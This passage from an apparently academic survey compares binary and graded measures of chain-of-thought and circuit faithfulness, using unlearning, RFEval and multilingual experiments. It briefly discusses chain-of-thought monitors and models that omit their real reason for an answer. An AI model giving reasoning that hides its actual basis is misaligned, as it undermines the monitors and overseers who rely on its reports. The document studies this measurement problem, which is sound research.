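Under any of these assumptions, one counterexample is enough to fail a method, but passing it would require checking a huge number of inputs, so researchers had published one disproof after another. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this to continue because an explanation is an approximation that leaves out some of what the model does, and on some inputs it will differ from the model's actual reasoning. There are exceptions, such as the Tracr models, which short programs describe completely. But a complete explanation of a large language model would be about as complicated as the network.

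Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) proposed grading faithfulness in two ways. One is by model and task, since a method might explain judgements of film reviews well and question answering badly. The other is by region of the input space, down to a single input. They wanted to be able to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" for practical use, but they left the formulas to others.

Miller and colleagues adopted this view for circuits. They call faithfulness a continuum and urge researchers to test how circuits perform in the worst case as well as on average. Chain-of-thought researchers often returned to yes-or-no labels, assigned by judges of differing strictness or by human annotators. Even Zaman and Srivastava, who object to calling a chain of thought unfaithful just because it omits a hint, use a test that scores each one 0 or 1.

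### Four meanings of "graded"

A faithfulness score of 0.8 could mean any of the following:

| What the number measures | Meaning of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Strength of the effect on one case | Damaging the reasoning lowered the answer's probability by 0.8 |
| Share of cases with an effect | Damaging the reasoning changed the answer on 80% of questions |
| Share of the process explained | The explanation covers 80% of what produced the output |
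| Confidence in the verdict | The verdict "faithful" has an 80% chance of being right |

Jacovi and Goldberg combine two quantities when they call for criteria that measure the "extent and likelihood" of faithfulness. A user would want to treat an explanation known to be half complete differently from one that has an even chance of being complete.

The share of the process explained is closest to the ordinary meaning of "partly faithful", but it is also the hardest to measure. Nobody has a full list of the influences on a large model's answer, so nobody can calculate what share of them a chain of thought mentions. A circuit's faithfulness ratio measures how much of the output score the circuit recovers, not how much of the process it explains, and two circuits could each recover 80% through different mechanisms. Confidence in a claim is also different from the share explained. Mahale's acceptance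 rule, for example, grades how many analyses agree on a claim about a circuit, which doesn't show how much of the model that claim explains.

Applying a cutoff to each case can help distinguish how high an explanation scores from how often it scores well, which the mean can't do. For example, an explanation that scores 0.8 on every case has the same mean as one that scores 1 on 80% of cases and 0 on the rest. With a cutoff of 0.9, the first passes on no cases and the second passes on 80% of them.

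| | 0.8 on every case | 1 on 80% of cases, 0 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of cases above 0.75 | 100% | 80% |
| Share of cases above 0.9 | 0% | 80% |
| Worst case | 0.8 | 0 |

The two explanations have the same mean score, but a cutoff of 0.75 for each case favours the first and a cutoff of 0.9 favours the second. The first is better for someone who needs a rough guide to every case, and the second is better for someone who can recognise the bad cases and discard them. Neither could choose from the mean alone, so it helps to publish the scores for individual cases, or at least their distribution.

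### More answers or stronger effects

The multilingual experiments by Resck and colleagues show how much this can matter with real data. In one test they changed a word of the reasoning to its opposite and measured the drop in the log-probability of the original answer. On knowledge questions, the average drop was about 1.2 larger in Yoruba than in English. To find out why, they split the average in two:

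average drop ≈ share of answers that drop by more than 0.01 × average drop among those answers

The share of affected answers rose from 4% in English to 35% in Yoruba. The average drop among these answers showed no significant trend across the eight languages. Models therefore relied on their reasoning for more answers in languages with less training text, but not more strongly for each of those answers.

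The average log-probability shift alone doesn't show how many answers depend on the altered word. Suppose 4% of English answers and 35% of Yoruba answers are affected, and the log-probability of each affected answer drops by 4. The averages are then 0.04 × 4 = 0.16 for English and 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 for Yoruba. They would be the same if every English answer dropped by 0.16 and every Yoruba answer by 1.4, but then every answer would depend on the altered word.

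On mathematics and logic questions, the overall average stayed almost flat because two opposite trends cancelled out. Going by the fitted slopes, the share of affected answers was about 16 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English, but the average drop among those answers was about 2.3 smaller.

An answer-change rate shows frequency better than the average does, but it counts only changed answers, so its slope on knowledge questions implies a rise of only 11 points from English to Yoruba. It also mixes frequency with strength, because it can rise either when more answers are affected or when the same answers are affected more strongly.

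The jump from 4% to 35% may overstate the difference in reliance, because the 0.01 cutoff is easier to reach when a model is less confident. Lowering the log odds of an answer by 1 takes a probability of 0.9999 to 0.9997, which is too small a change to count, but it takes 0.95 to 0.87, which does count. Across all questions, 93% of English answers but only 63% of Yoruba answers had a probability above 0.99. Controlling for confidence only changed the slope of the average shift on knowledge questions from −0.16 to −0.14 for each tenfold increase in training text, but it reduced the slope of the answer-change rate from −0.014 to −0.006. Resck and colleagues don't report this control for the share of affected answers. The models also produced a usable chain of thought and answer for 97% of English questions but only 35% of Yoruba ones, so the Yoruba sample may not be typical.

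The pattern also doesn't hold for every intervention. Replacing the reasoning with dots gave a similar result on knowledge questions. But when the researchers kept only the first third of the reasoning, the share of affected answers hardly varied with the language, and knowledge and reasoning questions differed in the strength of the effect.

A grade for a group of inputs may also be useless for a single input. After the one-word change, average confidence and average drop on knowledge questions had a correlation of −0.97 across languages. Within a language, the correlation between an answer's confidence and its drop was about zero. A monitor could therefore predict more reliance on reasoning in Yoruba than in English, but it couldn't use the model's confidence to identify which Yoruba answers relied on reasoning.

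### Hard and soft scores from unlearning

Some researchers calculate a yes-or-no score and a graded one from the same intervention. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, start from the problem that a model may still know what an experimenter has deleted from its reasoning text. They therefore change the model's weights:

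1. Have the model write a chain of thought, and split it into sentences.
2. Train a copy of the model to make one sentence less probable, while keeping its predictions on other reasoning steps close to the original.
3. Ask the copy for the answer directly, without any written reasoning.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy for each sentence.

For step *i*, the soft score is

soft(i) = p(original answer, original model) − p(original answer, model without step i)

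A chain's hard score is 1 if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. If unlearning a step lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the soft score is 0.3, but the step doesn't make the hard score 1, because the original answer is still the most likely. The paper gives the soft score's range as 0 to 1, but the score is negative when unlearning a step makes the original answer more likely, which did happen.

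Tutek and colleagues use the soft score to find the steps that matter most and the hard score to decide whether the chain is faithful. The hard score is lenient, since a chain of eight steps scores 1 even if seven of them had no effect. Longer chains are also more likely to pass under the "at least one" rule. If each step independently has a 10% chance of changing the answer, a chain of four steps passes 34% of the time and a chain of eight steps 57%.

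For Llama-3-8B on the ARC Challenge science questions, unlearning changed the answer for 19.8% of steps, and 39.6% of chains passed. With about eight steps per chain, more than 80% of chains would have passed if the steps' effects were independent. The changes must therefore be concentrated in certain chains, where roughly half the steps changed the answer. In some of these, the model may have given its top answers nearly equal probability, so almost any change to its weights would have altered the answer.

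Tutek and colleagues regard the hard score as a lower bound on faithfulness. A chain can score 0 because the model is unfaithful, because the unlearning didn't work, or because the model had another route to the same answer, so a 0 doesn't prove unfaithfulness. But the score is a lower bound only if side effects never change an answer. In the Llama experiment, unlearning a step also changed 1.7% of the answers to unrelated questions. Over eight steps, independent side effects at that rate would let about 13% of chains pass. Most of the 39.6% probably reflects faithfulness, since 19.8% per step is far above 1.7%, but the true figure could be lower.

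The hard score also depends on how strongly the researchers unlearn. In a trial with 30 of the science questions, the score rose from 13% to 47% and then 70% as they increased the learning rate, while the share of unrelated answers that stayed the same fell from 99% to 98% and then 81%. They chose the setting that erased the most while leaving about 95% of unrelated answers unchanged, so the yes-or-no verdict depends on that cutoff too.

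### RFEval's conditions

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, use a binary definition with several conditions. They first let a model answer a problem normally. Then they run it again with a flawed argument for a wrong answer inserted at the start of its reasoning, and let it continue. A judge model reads off which answer each part of the output supports. The model is faithful on that problem only if all of the following hold:

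- In the normal output, the reasoning, any explanation and the answer support the same option, or a later part explicitly identifies what was wrong with an earlier one.
- The output after the insertion meets the same requirement, with the inserted argument counted as its first part.
- The insertion changed the option supported by the model's own reasoning or by its answer.

The test excludes problems where the inserted argument supports the option the model's normal reasoning already favoured. Across seven tasks and twelve open models, 49.7% of the remaining cases were unfaithful.

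Oddly, a model fails the last condition if it notices the planted mistake, says so explicitly, and returns to its original answer. Its output meets the consistency requirement, but neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed from the normal run. This is the only way to fail the last condition alone. The inserted argument always supports a different option from the normal reasoning, so a model that returns to its original position must have departed from the argument, and it can do so consistently only by identifying the flaw. Han and colleagues include a self-correction among their examples of faithful responses, but under their formula it qualifies only if the model ends up with a different position.

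Models with similar overall faithfulness rates can fail for different reasons, so the results for each condition are more useful for comparing models than the combined verdict. Magistral-Small was faithful in 26.1% of cases and gpt-oss-120b in 27.5%. But Han and colleagues attribute 75% of Magistral-Small's failures to the insertion having no influence, compared with 36% for gpt-oss-120b, which more often gave an inconsistent output after the insertion. If the cases without influence met the other conditions, most of Magistral-Small's failures were open corrections of a planted error, which few people would call unfaithful.

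Requiring an output to meet every condition also makes the verdict depend on how many checks the researchers make. When Han and colleagues checked each reasoning step instead of the reasoning as a whole, the share of faithful cases fell from 58.5% to 30.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 73.3% to 47.2% for Qwen3-32B. If each transition between parts has a 95% chance of being consistent, an output with three transitions passes 86% of the time and one with ten passes 60% of the time. Longer chains tend to fail RFEval's step-by-step version but pass the hard unlearning test, even if their individual steps are as good as those of shorter chains.

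### What verdicts and grades are for

The best argument for a binary verdict is that people have to make yes-or-no decisions, and a score of 0.7 doesn't settle them. A monitor either sends a chain of thought to a human reviewer or lets it through, and an auditor either accepts a circuit as evidence or does not.

A binary verdict can also make a claim easier to refute, provided the cutoff is fixed in advance. Without a cutoff, a researcher can describe a ratio of 0.6 as capturing much of a behaviour and 0.9 as capturing most of it, and hardly any result would count against the circuit. A graded prediction, such as "the ratio on new prompts will be between 0.85 and 0.95", can be refuted too, and it is more specific than "the circuit is faithful".

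Counterexamples also matter more than Jacovi and Goldberg allow when a user depends on the worst case. An explanation that fails on one film review is no reason to give up the method, but a model that omits its real reason in one case out of a thousand may be unacceptable if those are exactly the cases a monitor is meant to catch.

However, a cutoff discards information. Readers who have only the labels can't apply a stricter cutoff later, because that requires the scores. Summary scores also lose information. For example, CPR and CMD remove the need to choose a circuit size, but they don't show at which sizes the circuits work.

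The graded and binary definitions are closer than they seem, because anyone using a graded score to decide whether an explanation is "sufficiently faithful" also needs a cutoff. They differ mainly on whether that cutoff belongs in the definition of faithfulness or in each decision that uses the score. Different users have different needs, which favours setting the cutoff for each decision.

### Setting the cutoff from the costs of errors

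One compromise is to publish a graded score and let each user choose a cutoff from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *a* be the cost of accepting an unfaithful explanation, *r* the cost of rejecting a faithful one, and *p* the probability that an explanation with a given score is faithful. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a, and rejecting it p × r. Accepting is cheaper if

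p > a / (a + r)

Suppose researchers have scored 1,000 chains of thought and know which are faithful:

| Score | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 285 | 15 | 95% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| Below 0.4 | 35 | 165 | 17.5% |

An auditor considers accepting an unfaithful chain nine times as bad as rejecting a faithful one, so a = 9 and r = 1, and p has to be above 90%. A developer looking for ideas about a bug loses little by following a wrong lead and twice as much by missing a good one, so a = 1 and r = 2, and p only has to be above 33%.

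| Accept chains scoring at least | Unfaithful accepted | Faithful rejected | Auditor's cost | Developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 | 365 | 500 | 745 |
| 0.6 | 75 | 125 | 800 | 325 |
| 0.4 | 185 | 35 | 1,700 | 255 |
| Accept all | 350 | 0 | 3,150 | 350 |
| Reject all | 0 | 650 | 650 | 1,300 |

The auditor should use a cutoff of 0.8 and the developer one of 0.4. A shared cutoff of 0.6 would be worse for both. If the auditor considered a false acceptance twenty times as bad as a false rejection, the probability of faithfulness required for acceptance would be 95.2%, just above the 95% in the top group. Rejecting everything would then be the auditor's best option, and the score would be of no use to the auditor.

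The calculation depends on the share of faithful chains at each score, which can't be found without knowing which chains are faithful. Human labels are a doubtful substitute. The shares may also be wrong for another model. If unfaithful chains were three times as common relative to faithful ones, the top group would have 45 unfaithful chains for every 285 faithful ones. Only 86% of the group would then be faithful, so the auditor should no longer accept even the highest scores. Users should also state how they weigh each kind of error before they see the results, or they can adjust the weights until they can accept the explanation they prefer.

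Some uses of a circuit don't require deciding which circuits count as faithful, because the expected loss depends directly on how often the circuit's answer differs from the model's. Suppose someone wants to predict a model's answers from a circuit instead of running the whole model. If a wrong prediction costs 100 times as much as running the model, using the circuit saves money only when it gives the model's answer on more than 99% of prompts. A faithfulness ratio of 87% can't replace this share of matching answers, because circuits with the same ratio can give very different numbers of wrong answers.
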